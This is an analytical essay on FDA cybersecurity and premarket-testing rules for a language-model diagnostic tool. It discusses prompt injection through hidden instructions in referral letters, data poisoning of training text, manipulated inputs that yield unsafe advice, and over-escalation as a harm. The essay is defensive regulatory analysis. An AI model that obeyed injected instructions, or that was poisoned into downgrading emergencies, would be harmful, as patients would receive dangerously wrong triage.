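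Congress requires makers to patch known, unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that they can justify, and to patch critical ones that could cause "uncontrolled risks" as soon as possible. The statute sets no deadline in days for either. The FDA considers a risk uncontrolled if the remaining danger to patients is unacceptable despite existing safeguards. In the example tool, an outdated component that outsiders can't reach could wait for the regular cycle, but a flaw that lets outsiders lower urgency levels would need a patch as soon as possible.

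These duties are legally enforceable. Won and Shapiro (2023), in *It's the Law Now*, noted that security information would join the FDA's "refuse to accept" checklist in October 2023, allowing the agency to turn away an incomplete application before reviewing it. Breaking the rules on processes and patches is also a prohibited act. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) warns that a company that wrongly certifies its compliance to the government may face a case under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for federal money. Medcrypt's *From QMSR to the EU CRA* reports that in the first half of 2026 the FDA issued its first public warning letter to cite a failure in handling a vulnerability. Medcrypt sells security services to device makers, so it has an interest in making the rules look strict.

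The main gap is that the duties begin only when a maker submits an application. A device that the FDA cleared in 2020 is not subject to section 524B until its maker plans a change that requires a new application. Congress did preserve the FDA's general authority over the security of older devices.

### The FDA's cybersecurity guidance

The FDA revised its guidance in June 2025 to explain section 524B, and again on 3 February 2026, largely to match the new quality system regulation. FDA's *Cybersecurity* web page still lists the 2025 version, even though it includes news from June 2026, so a company could easily work from the outdated version. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the recommendations are not binding.

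The FDA describes an alarm system for a nursing station that lacks the encryption to resist a recently discovered threat. If the maker can't supply adequate evidence that the alarm is safe, the agency would probably refuse 510(k) clearance. The maker can't rely on the alarm's similarity to an older product if attackers have since learned how to break that product.

The work starts with threat modelling, in which the maker maps the whole system, works out how someone could attack each part, and chooses countermeasures. The FDA recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, block or replay messages. For the example tool, the map would include the doctor's browser, the maker's servers, the connection to the rented model, and the guidelines the tool looks up. The maker should also treat text from outside the system as untrusted, because a language model may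 take a sentence in a referral letter as an instruction rather than as medical information.

The maker then documents the security architecture, which is how the parts connect and what protects each connection. The FDA asks for at least four views of it: the whole system, the route by which updates arrive, the situations in which a breach could affect safety, and attacks that could harm many patients at once. The last view matters a great deal for the example tool because every customer uses the same service, so one altered line in its instructions could change diagnoses in hundreds of clinics within minutes.

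Besides checking that the features work, testing includes tests with malformed and unexpected inputs, scans for known flaws, and penetration testing, in which skilled testers try to break in. The maker should report how independent the testers were and repeat the tests regularly after release, perhaps every year. The FDA also recommends tracking the share of known vulnerabilities the maker has fixed, how long each fix took, and how long it then took to reach devices in use.

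Labels should tell users how to set up the device securely, how to get updates, and when support will end. The maker can pass a risk to users only if they can manage it. A hospital's IT department can configure a firewall, but a patient with chest pain can't, so nearly all of this work stays with the maker in the patients' version. The maker should also warn users in advance that the danger will grow if they keep using the device after support ends.

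### Threats specific to AI

In the January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA names seven risks that an attacker could create or worsen in an AI-enabled device. The table applies them to the example tool.

| Threat | What an attacker does | Possible effect on the example tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Plants false or altered training data | It learns a false link between symptoms and a disease |
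| Model inversion or stealing | Works out details of a model, or copies it | A rival copies the product, or private details emerge |
| Model evasion | Crafts an input that produces a wrong output | An emergency comes out as routine |
| Data leakage | Gets at training data or users' inputs | Patients' histories become public |
| Overfitting | Makes the model fit certain data too closely | It fails on slightly unusual cases |
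| Model bias | Introduces or exploits a bias | One group of patients gets worse answers |
| Performance drift | Shifts the data little by little | Accuracy falls too slowly for anyone to notice |

Overfitting, bias and drift also happen without an attacker, so a maker that finds one of them may not know whether it has a security problem. The list also seems to be written for classifiers. The FDA describes evasion as causing "incorrect classifications" and doesn't mention instructions hidden in ordinary text, which is probably the most obvious way to attack the example tool.

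Research suggests that both corrupted training data and manipulated inputs deserve attention. Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that replacing 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation made harmful errors more likely, though the model still matched others on standard tests. In *JAMA Network Open* later that year, Lee and colleagues reported that manipulated inputs led commercial models to give unsafe treatment advice in 94.4% of simulated conversations. They tested small, inexpensive models that are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about the best current ones, but a company that rents the cheapest model available should take it seriously.

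For AI components, the FDA wants at least penetration testing and tests with malformed input. Malformed-input tests are less useful for language models than for most software, because a dangerous input to a language model can be a well-formed sentence. The suggested defence against evasion, checking that inputs fit an expected pattern, is also less useful for text than for scans. A program can reject a scan of the wrong size, but patients describe symptoms such as chest pain in too many ways for a fixed pattern to cover.

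Another suggested defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on hostile examples so that it learns to resist them. The FDA warns that this can reduce accuracy and wants makers to explain how they handled the trade-off. For example, a model trained to discount dramatic language might be harder to manipulate but might also give less weight to a frightened patient's account.

This part of the draft is not legally binding, but FDA reviewers already seem to be acting on the same concerns. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about data poisoning, data control and access to personal data since the draft appeared. It says the questions have surprised companies whose products have nothing more than a USB port.

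### A bill of materials for a language model

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, which helps people find the products that contain a faulty one. In December 2021 the FDA warned about a serious flaw in Log4j, a small piece of logging software inside many medical devices and business systems. A hospital with such a list for each device could have searched for "Log4j" instead of having to ask each manufacturer.

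Section 524B requires the maker to give the FDA a list of the device's software components. The FDA recommends, but does not require, giving the list to users too. It should cover the maker's own code, bought and open-source components, and the components those depend on. The FDA also asks whether anyone still maintains each component and when support will end.

For the example tool, the list would work well for the web server, the database and the encryption library. The model might appear as a single line with a supplier, a name and a version number. If researchers found a flaw in that version, hospitals could use this line to see which of their products contain it. This works only if the version number identifies one fixed model, rather than whatever the supplier is running that day.

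The model's line in the software bill of materials contains almost no information about what the model learned. Training data aren't software components, and the FDA doesn't recommend listing them. If one model were trained on clean text and another on poisoned text, but both ran on identical software, their bills of materials would match apart from the model's name. A scanner that compares the list with a database of known flaws would therefore pass both.

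The maker could add to the bill of materials the data it used for its own tuning, the instructions it gives the model, and the guidelines the tool looks up. This would help because an attacker may find these easier to reach than the original training text. But the maker still couldn't list everything in the original training set, since even the model's developer doesn't fully know its contents. A clean bill of materials is therefore good evidence about the program around the model but very weak evidence about the model itself. Only tests of the model's behaviour can provide the missing evidence, and they may miss a problem that appears only with an input nobody thought to test.

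### Patching learned behaviour

In its February 2026 guidance, the FDA treats a patch under section 524B as a change to the device's code that addresses a cyber risk. This definition suits a faulty login page, where a programmer can find the bad lines and replace them. It fits poorly when a hidden sentence in a referral letter can distort the tool's output, because that behaviour comes from the model's billions of parameters and there may be no single faulty part to replace.

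It makes more sense to count retraining the model as a patch than to exclude it. The guidance cites a definition of software that includes stored data as well as programs, and a model's weights are stored data. A stricter reading would excuse makers from fixing some of the most serious flaws only because of the kind of file that contains them.

The maker of the example tool can't retrain a model it rents, but it could strip suspicious text before the model sees it, have a separate program check urgency levels, rewrite the instructions, or switch off the import of outside letters. The first two clearly change code. Switching off a function is often the quickest way to protect patients.

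Retraining a model or giving it new instructions may only make an attack succeed less often, whereas a correct change to a login page closes the hole. Suppose a fix cuts an attack's success rate from 20% to 1%. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who can try 100 times still has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The maker should therefore also limit repeated attempts, and it shouldn't count such a flaw as fixed in its statistics just because it has released an update.

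Another gap in the guidance is that replacing one version of a language model with another could count as a change unlikely to affect security. The FDA includes in that category a change to an algorithm that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity alone. But the new version may be much easier or harder to manipulate, so the maker should repeat its security tests whenever the model changes, including when the supplier makes the change.

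### Whether a security fix needs new clinical testing

A maker has to decide whether a fix needs a new application and whether it needs new testing. Under FDA guidance from 2017, a change made only to strengthen security, with no other effect on the device, generally doesn't need a new 510(k). Replacing an encryption library would normally qualify. If a fix changes which diagnosis the software lists first, the exception doesn't apply, whatever the fix's purpose. The maker would then have to assess whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised change control plan already covers it.

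Makers must do some testing in either case, because the quality system rules require them to validate their software. The FDA recommends that they keep the original test suites and tools so they can check patches quickly. For the example tool, the maker would run the same cases before and after the fix and review every answer that changed.

Average accuracy isn't enough to show that a fix is safe. Imagine that a fix changes the top diagnosis in 60 of 2,000 cases, 30 for the better and 30 for the worse. Accuracy stays the same, but if five of the 30 that got worse are heart attacks that the tool now labels as muscle strain, the fix is dangerous. The maker should set a separate limit on how often a fix can move emergency cases to a lower urgency level. If this happens in none of 300 emergency cases, the maker can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to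 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases, again with none downgraded.

Software can work through 3,000 stored cases in hours if the maker has prepared them in advance. New studies with doctors or patients take far longer, and I see no good reason to demand one for every fix. They are worth the delay when a fix changes how people use the tool. For instance, if a fix adds so many warnings that doctors start ignoring them, a test of the software alone won't reveal the harm.

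### Long-lived devices

Many devices stay in use long after their software is out of date. *Next Steps Toward Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues) describes legacy devices as ones that still do their main job but may be vulnerable to attack. Hospitals are understandably reluctant to replace a working scanner just because its operating system is old.

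Security repairs can take a long time, as they did for the pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, later part of Abbott. An independent research firm found vulnerabilities in 2016, and the FDA issued a warning in January 2017. Abbott released an update for the pacemakers that August. In April 2018 it released another update for certain implanted heart devices, which also addressed the problem of batteries running down too early. Some devices can't be repaired with an update. In 2019 the FDA advised patients to replace some Medtronic insulin pumps, and in 2021 Fresenius Kabi found that about 1,200 of its infusion pumps needed new hardware.

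The FDA knows of no patient injuries from security incidents in any of the cases on its list, and of no deliberate attack on a particular device in clinical use. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because old devices may not keep records that would reveal an attack. The documented harm has come mainly from ransomware that made whole systems unavailable. For the example tool, an outage during a busy night may be more likely than a secretly altered diagnosis.

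AI may make the past a poor guide to future security risks. According to Medcrypt, AI is making it easier for attackers to find and exploit flaws. Makers can use the same methods to find flaws first in products their engineers still work on, but if nobody maintains a device, only attackers benefit.

Cryptography, the mathematics used to keep messages secret and prove where they came from, is also a problem because an algorithm that is safe when a device goes on sale may become breakable years later. Quantum computers could eventually break some of the older algorithms, and the newer US standards are designed to resist quantum attacks.

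Device makers can prepare by finding out where they use older algorithms. The FDA recommends choosing cryptography that should stay strong for a device's whole service life, but this is hard to predict when the device may be used for decades. Small devices may lack the power or memory to run a stronger replacement, a limit Chase and colleagues note for security algorithms in general. The FDA also lists a change of encryption algorithm among the changes that may need a new application, so if many devices had to switch, the agency could receive many applications at once.

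Makers should replace vulnerable cryptographic signatures while they can still trust them. Devices often use these signatures to check that an update really came from the maker. If attackers learned to forge them, they could send a false update through the channel the maker needs to deliver the fix.

The example tool should be easier to fix, since it runs on servers that its maker can update centrally. But a hospital may want to use the tool for ten years, while the model's developer may withdraw the model after one or two. The FDA recommends planning for the replacement of third-party components that lose support. For this tool, that means having a second model tested and ready before the first is withdrawn.

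### Fast patching or stability

The argument for fast patching is strongest for a shared online service, because a flaw there exposes every customer and a single update can protect them all. The FDA also expects a known vulnerability to become easier to exploit over time, so delay favours attackers.

But the same central update can spread a mistake to every clinic overnight. Doctors learn how a tool tends to behave, and the accuracy figures on its label describe the version the maker tested. If the tool's answers change every week, the doctors' experience and the label are of little use. Supporters of stability can also point out that a bad update is certain to harm patients, while the attack may never happen.

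Whether to release a security patch before fully checking it depends on how likely an attack is and how many patients it could affect. For example, suppose the tool handles 10,000 cases a day, of which 500 are emergencies, and a full check takes a week. Releasing the patch unchecked might cause the tool to miss an extra 0.1% of emergencies, or 3.5 over the week. An attack that hid every emergency for one day would cause 500 misses. Immediate release is then better if the chance of such an attack that week is above 0.7%. If the flaw lets an attacker affect only one patient at a time, waiting is probably safer.

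Nobody can estimate the chance of an attack precisely, so a maker shouldn't treat 0.7% as a rule. The size of the possible harm is easier to judge and should count for more than how clever or alarming the flaw is.

The maker can often avoid the choice by separating security fixes from other changes, as the FDA recommends. It can repair the code around the model immediately, since this should leave most answers unchanged, and restrict the affected function while it tests any change to the model. This is harder with a rented model, because the supplier may combine a security fix with new abilities in one release. The maker then can't get the fix without accepting the other changes.

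## Testing before release: risk and competence

A maker has to persuade the FDA that the first version of its product is good enough to sell. Nobody has settled what the maker should have to show when the product is a language model that suggests diagnoses. The FDA's most detailed ideas so far are in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the discussion paper it published on 18 August 2026.

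### The paper's history and status

The 30-page paper grew out of the advisory committee's November 2024 meeting and contains 26 numbered questions, according to Innolitics. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the paper's goal of a "nimble regulatory approach" that gives patients timely access to safe and effective devices.

The paper is not guidance, and the FDA takes no position in it on legal authority. The agency says the paper does not set out even proposed expectations for the evidence in future applications. The FDA could therefore refuse an application from a company that followed every suggestion, or authorise one from a company that followed none.

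FDA decisions on individual products may shape policy sooner than any document does. Covington notes that the first predetermined change control plans appeared in 2020, years before Congress or FDA guidance dealt with them. The maker of the example tool could learn more from the first authorisation of a similar product than from the discussion paper.

### The two risk axes

The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis is the activity the function performs and how independently it does so. It has four levels:

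1. Non-directive information, such as a score for cardiovascular risk.
2. Action-directing information, such as a strong push to seek emergency care.
3. Action that the software takes under a clinician's supervision.
4. Action that the software takes autonomously.

The other axis is how severe the harm could be if someone relied on a wrong output. It runs from limited to severe, and risk rises along both axes.

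Innolitics reports several of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash is low on the grid. Advising someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust a background dose of insulin, is high, even though the software only gives advice. Software that autonomously prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat would rank below software that autonomously started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The law firm WSGR notes that an autonomous function therefore isn't always in the highest-risk group.

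Risk also depends on the user. The same output may be riskier for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist. Even a function that only reports a measurement can be dangerous if the user has no way to check it.

The FDA has not placed anything like the example tool on the grid in detail, but its examples suggest roughly these positions:

| Output of the example tool | Activity | Harm if wrong |
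|---|---|---|
| Doctors' version: anaemia, underactive thyroid, heart failure, in that order | Between non-directive and action-directing | Moderate, since a blood test would probably expose the mistake |
| Doctors' version: "Send to the emergency department now" | Action-directing | Limited to moderate if the alarm is false |
| Doctors' version: a heart attack marked as routine | Action-directing | Severe |
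| Patients' version: a general explanation of anaemia | Non-directive | Limited |
| Patients' version: "This looks like muscle strain and can wait" | Action-directing | Severe |

Telling a patient to wait directs their actions as much as telling them to call an ambulance. It may also be more dangerous, because a patient who stays at home gets no second opinion.

Neither version takes action. If the maker let the doctors' version order blood tests with a doctor's approval, that function would move to the third level. Ordering them without approval would move it to the fourth.

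The grid applies to functions, but users of the example tool reach all of its functions through one text box. The maker should therefore plan its testing around the riskiest output that a realistic user could get. Testing the tool only as a source of general explanations isn't enough, because someone with chest pain may use it. Both versions so tested belong in the action-directing column near the severe end, with the patients' version higher because a doctor using the other version has some chance of catching an error.

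Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On her reading, the activity axis takes the place of probability, since less oversight makes a wrong output more likely to hurt someone. But the axis leaves out how often the output is wrong. Suppose an autonomous tool errs in 1% of cases, while an advisory tool errs in 10% and its users act on 40% of those errors. The autonomous tool causes wrong action in 1% of cases and the advisory tool in 4%, yet the autonomous tool sits further along the axis. This omission is acceptable if the FDA uses the grid only to decide how much testing to demand, because nobody knows the error rate before testing, but the grid would be a poor way to rank finished products.

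### Disclaimers, drifting conversations and needless alarms

The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" therefore doesn't make an output less directive, because a patient who reads "this is probably muscle strain, but talk to your doctor" still learns that there is no hurry.

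Marketing language doesn't lower a product's risk level. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* warns companies that an output might count as action-directing even if they label the product as purely informational.

The model's output can also become more directive during a conversation. Suppose a man asks the patients' version what can cause a tight chest, and it gives him a general list. He adds that he is 58, smokes, and carried boxes yesterday, and it ranks muscle strain first. When he asks whether he can sleep on it, it replies that rest is reasonable tonight. The first output was non-directive and the last advised him to stay at home, although the maker changed nothing in between.

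Innolitics reports that the FDA would judge such conversations by how they would realistically unfold. Tests that ask single questions would never reach the man's third message, so the maker needs test conversations about as long as real ones, including some in which the user keeps pressing for reassurance.

A nervous maker might try to avoid all this by sending everybody to the emergency department. The FDA counts that as harm too. Suppose 10,000 people use the patients' version and 200 of them have an emergency:

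| | Emergencies missed | Needless hospital visits |
|---|---|---|
| Sends everyone | 0 | 9,800 |
| Recognises 98% of emergencies and also sends 10% of the others | 4 | 980 |

Hall Render lists the harms of too much escalation as unnecessary care, strain on resources, anxiety, and less trust over time. The loss of trust could cancel the apparent safety advantage in the first row. If blanket warnings led one in ten of the 200 people with emergencies to ignore the advice, 20 would stay at home. Some people would also ignore the more selective tool, but probably fewer, because its warnings carry more information.

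### What the FDA means by competence

The FDA's reason for a new approach is that nobody can test every input. A questionnaire with only 30 yes-or-no symptoms has more than a billion combinations of answers, and people don't describe symptoms in yes-or-no form. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency's view that evaluating "every conceivable input" may be unreasonable. Medical schools can't test students on every case either, so they examine a range of abilities and then supervise practice.

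The FDA considers a device competent if it shows the clinical knowledge, analytical ability, safe behaviour and generalisability that its intended use requires. Generalisability means that the device keeps these abilities across the conditions it is likely to meet. The FDA would assess the finished device as users will encounter it. A high score for the rented model alone would be weak evidence of the example tool's competence, because the maker's instructions, guideline search and screen design can all change the result.

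A diagnostic tool's competence depends on how serious its errors are and whether it signals uncertainty, as well as on its accuracy. Suppose two tools each rank the right diagnosis first in 90 of 100 cases. The first tool's ten errors are all on minor rashes, and it marks those answers as uncertain. Four of the second tool's ten errors are on heart attacks, and it presents those answers as certain. The two are equally accurate, but only the first is close to competent to advise patients.

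A device that passed the FDA's competence assessment would get ordinary permission for sale for its stated intended use, not the equivalent of a medical licence. A licence lets a person practise medicine broadly, and a licensing board can revoke it for misconduct. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA cites two recent studies that argue generative AI is too broad, adaptive and opaque for the current device framework. They propose regulation modelled on medical training, licensing examinations and supervised practice. The FDA borrows the general idea but keeps it within device regulation.

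The comparison with doctors has a serious weakness. An examiner can assume, for example, that a medical student is able to notice that a patient has turned grey or realise that a frightened person has left something out, but a model's exam results don't support those assumptions. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023, and Bean and colleagues later found that ordinary people did badly at naming their conditions when using models that did very well alone. The FDA seems to allow for this, because the exam is only the first stage of its plan.

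In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, objects to the word "competence". It asks the FDA to test the specific tasks a device should perform, such as gathering information or recognising when to escalate, without implying that the device has general or human-like competence. In practice the difference may be small, since the FDA would also choose its tests according to intended use. But the Chamber has a point about how people would read the word. "Found competent by the FDA" on a patient's phone would suggest something close to a doctor, even if the small print said otherwise.

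### The ten benchmark elements

The first stage is benchmarking, or running the finished device through many standard cases outside patient care. Innolitics gives the fullest account of the ten elements the FDA proposes. Three concern safety, four concern clinical proficiency, two concern generalisability, and one applies only to software agents. The right-hand column of the table adds a possible test for the example tool.

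| Element | What the FDA wants tested | Possible test for the example tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | How soon the device escalates as a case develops, and whether it reassures or alarms people too much | A patient mentions jaw pain only in the third message |
| Staying within scope | Hostile prompts, hidden instructions, emotional manipulation and gradual drift, as well as needless refusals | A referral letter contains an instruction to mark the case as routine |
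| Calibration and deferral | False confidence, especially about disputed or outdated information | The history fits two diseases equally well |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, reasons to avoid a treatment, and special groups of patients | A pregnant woman is short of breath |
| Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, the completeness of the list, and settling on an answer too early | A woman types only "always tired" |
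| Quantities | Doses by weight or kidney function, conversion of units, and implausible values | A haemoglobin result appears as 8 g/dL in one case and 80 g/L in another |
| Communication | Readability, empathy, coercive language and automation bias | Patients explain in their own words what "within a week" means |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, changes of order and long conversations | The same history runs 20 times with small changes |
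| Subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy | People with different vocabularies describe the same heart attack |
| Conduct of agents | Planning within safe limits, noticing when a connected tool fails, and human checkpoints before irreversible actions | Needed only if the tool can order or book something |

A tool is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often it is right. Of 100 diagnoses given a probability of 80% each, about 80 should be correct. Doctors could make good use of such figures, but a tool that gives 80% and is right half the time would be worse than one that gives no figure.

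Repeated runs matter because two different problems can produce the same average. Suppose the tool marks emergencies correctly 95% of the time. It might miss each emergency in about one run out of 20, or it might miss the same 5% of emergencies in every run. Running each case several times and taking the most urgent answer would help a lot with the first problem but not at all with the second, for which the maker would need to find out what the missed cases have in common.

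The element for agents matters because the chance of an error grows with each step of a task. If an agent performs each of ten steps correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the task correctly only about 90% of the time. A human checkpoint is most useful just before an irreversible step.

Some elements also conflict. A tool that resists emotional manipulation may discount a patient's justified fear, and one that asks every sensible follow-up question will take longer to tell a patient to call an ambulance. A maker should therefore set a separate pass mark for each element, because if it averaged the scores, good results for empathy and unit conversion could make up for missed strokes.

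The FDA wants makers to set their test methods and passing scores before testing. Otherwise, a company could run several versions of a test and submit only the one with the best results. Scoring rubrics would be based on clinical guidelines or validated by experts, and the people applying them would be independent of both the company and the model's developer.

### Published tests and models as graders

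According to WSGR, the FDA uses the term "benchmarking" mainly for published, reusable tests, though it would also consider tests that a company develops for its own device. Publishing a test lets reviewers compare products, but also makes the test more likely to become unreliable. Innolitics reports that the FDA names contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness as problems with public benchmarks.

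Contamination means the test cases were in the model's training text. Suppose the model was trained on 300 of 1,000 test cases, and the tool gets 98% of those right but 80% of the new ones. Its overall score is 85.4%, which overstates how well it would do with new patients by 5.4 percentage points. Saturation means most products score near the maximum. If one tool makes ten mistakes in 500 cases and another makes five, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the test no longer helps anyone choose between them. A new and difficult benchmark can still be unrepresentative if it consists of tidy case reports that look nothing like patients' messages.

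One remedy is to keep the cases secret. WSGR reports that the FDA asks whether qualified third parties could hold sequestered datasets, run some of the tests or supply expert judges. This is probably the best option. The holder would still need to replace cases regularly, because companies learn something about a secret test every time they see their score. Synthetic cases and simulated patients could provide many replacements, and the FDA asks how makers should account for the differences between these and real data. Those differences can be large. Bean and colleagues found that their simulated patients outperformed the real ones.

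Grading is the other bottleneck. Experts take a long time to mark ten thousand written answers, so makers would like a second language model to do it. According to an FDA summary of an advisory committee meeting, Dr Badano, whose team at the agency's device centre works on such methods, told the committee that expert evaluation was adaptable and clinically relevant but expensive and subjective. He said evaluation by models needed careful oversight to avoid problems such as leakage between models.

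In the discussion paper, the FDA appears to accept model graders in principle. Innolitics quotes the paper's statement that the rules on independence would still apply "when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics sells testing systems that use model graders and has lobbied for them since 2024, so it has an interest in reading the statement generously. Innolitics itself proposed that engineers and radiologists audit the grader, with acceptance rates above 95%.

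A threshold like that can be almost meaningless when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are unsafe. A grader that approved every answer would agree with the experts 98% of the time and catch none of the unsafe ones. A better grader might catch 16 of the 20, miss 4, and wrongly flag 29 safe answers. It would agree with the experts 96.7% of the time, slightly less than the grader that approved everything. So the maker needs to measure the grader separately on many answers that experts have found unsafe.

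Model graders seem reasonable for sorting thousands of routine answers if experts review every answer the grader flags and a random sample of those it passes. They are a poor choice as the only judge of answers about emergencies. It may also be hard to find a grader that is independent of the model it grades, since models from different developers may have learned the same mistakes from the same medical text.

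### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not show how a device performs with real users, so the FDA would add a second stage, clinical confirmation. It describes five forms, which Innolitics presents in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the device on stored information from real patients and compares its outputs with what turned out to be wrong with them. Synthetic cases can fill gaps where real data are thin.
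2. In a shadow deployment, the device runs alongside normal care, but the maker records its outputs and hides them from the people giving that care.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. In clinician adjudication, doctors judge how the device handled real cases, with or without blinding.
5. In a prospective study, researchers enrol patients and follow them according to a plan. Some of these studies are randomised trials.

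The FDA says that confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". Whether a study is needed would depend largely on the device's position on the grid. The order of the list isn't a good guide to which form of confirmation suits a particular product.

Shadow deployment would work well for the doctors' version. The tool could read the same histories as the doctors for a month, and the maker could then compare its lists of possible diagnoses with the final diagnoses. It would hardly work for the patients' version, because that tool asks follow-up questions and nobody would see them to answer. Actors playing patients would show much more, because they can act out a rare emergency as often as the maker likes, though unlike real patients they know their script and aren't afraid.

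Neither retrospective testing nor testing with actors shows what people do with the advice. In a retrospective test, the doctor never saw the tool's list, so the test can't show whether a wrong suggestion would have misled them. An actor pretending to have chest pain doesn't have to decide whether to seek care. Prospective studies therefore seem hard to avoid for patient-facing tools that judge urgency, at least for the first few products. Retrospective testing might be enough for a tool that explains a diagnosis a doctor has already made.

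Each method also needs a standard of comparison. Digital Health Insights quotes two options from the FDA: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a tool passes. A tool that gets 85 of 100 cases right would fail against a panel that gets 95 right but pass against a median clinician who gets 80. The FDA also asks whether to compare the tool with generalists or specialists, and notes that some intended uses call for measuring the performance of the human-AI team.

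WSGR also raises the more permissive option of comparing the device with the care people would get without it, such as a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. This is fair to patients in places with few doctors, who may be better off with an imperfect tool. But once the product is on sale, people who could have seen a doctor the next day will use it too. A maker who wants the easier comparison should have to show that its users lack timely access to a doctor.

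### How many cases are enough

Suppose the maker tests the patients' version on 300 emergencies and it recognises every one. As with the security fix that downgraded none of 300 emergencies, the maker can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 1%. That figure comes from a short calculation. If the tool misses a share *p* of emergencies, the chance that it gets through 300 independent cases without a miss is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

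(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of cases. If the tool handles 500 emergencies a day, a 1% miss rate means it misses five a day, or about 1,800 a year.

The same formula shows how tools of different quality would fare if the FDA required a clean result:

| True miss rate | Chance of no miss in 300 cases |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
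| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

The test is good at rejecting bad tools, but about a quarter of the time it would also reject a tool that misses only one emergency in 1,000. A larger test that allows a few misses would be fairer to good products, though it costs more.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 cases are independent. If the maker wrote 30 cases and reworded each one ten times, they aren't, and in the worst case a test with no misses only rules out miss rates above about 10%. The same limit applies to each type of emergency if the 300 cases cover ten types equally. If the software catches all 30 stroke cases, for example, the test doesn't show that it misses fewer than one stroke in 20.

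Real emergencies are also scarce. If 5% of users have one, a prospective study needs about 6,000 people to find 300. This is a good practical argument for the FDA's two stages, because the maker can build a benchmark with thousands of emergencies, then use a smaller clinical study to check that the benchmark covers the ways real people describe them.

The FDA acknowledges that some of these studies may have too few patients to measure traditional endpoints, such as improvements in health, and asks how makers should choose endpoints and sample sizes. Lenz finds the five forms reasonable and familiar from other devices, and she expects sample size and statistics to be the hard part. The FDA is also considering whether closer monitoring after release could make up for some uncertainty before it.

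### Disputes over the grid

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but argues that companies and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on them. It accepts that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an output less directive, but a maker learns from this only what won't lower a device's position. The Chamber wants objective criteria and worked examples from different branches of medicine.

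Covington also points out that the FDA doesn't explain how the grid relates to device Classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each part of it would require. WSGR replies in effect that the grid isn't meant to settle classification or evidence, though it probably gives some insight into the agency's thinking. That may be true of a discussion paper, but a maker has to know how large a study to pay for.

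The Chamber also worries that if a small difference in how the FDA describes a device led to a much heavier burden, companies would design their devices to avoid that burden instead of reducing the risk. For instance, the maker of the example tool might replace "investigate within a week" with "doctors usually investigate this within a week" so that the output counts as non-directive. Judging outputs on their substance should prevent this.

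The Chamber's requests for objective criteria and a continuum are difficult to satisfy together. Companies can design around the thresholds that objective criteria create, but without thresholds they would be unsure what is required. The FDA could partly reconcile the two requests by publishing many worked examples and increasing its demands in small steps. For example, the number of emergency test cases could rise gradually with risk, so that no maker suddenly needs a large trial.

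The FDA and the Chamber also disagree about software used by patients. The FDA suggests that patient-facing functions may belong higher on the consequences axis, because patients can't check the output. The Chamber objects to any such presumption and wants the FDA to look at how the output leads to clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews it first. The Chamber is right that an app that prepares questions for next month's appointment is less dangerous than one that changes a drug dose today. But this is only a weak reason to place the patients' version of the example tool lower on the axis, since its advice may determine whether the patient sees a doctor at all.

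### New names for old tests

Lenz makes the more basic criticism that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification (checking a product against its written specifications) and validation, which device makers already do. New names could confuse companies that have to fit generative AI into existing products and quality systems.

Makers normally derive their pass marks from design inputs, the written requirements they set before building a product. The FDA discusses how to test against pass marks but not how to write these requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Lenz also says this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk and assessment.

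The criticism seems correct, but makers can fill the gap. A design input for the patients' version could read: "When a user describes any of the 12 listed emergencies in ordinary language, the tool assigns the highest urgency level in its next reply, in at least 99.5% of cases." A maker can test that even if the reply is worded differently every time. The ten elements would work quite well as headings for such requirements. The number is hard to defend, because 99.5% still allows one missed emergency in 200, and the FDA has not said what rate it would tolerate.

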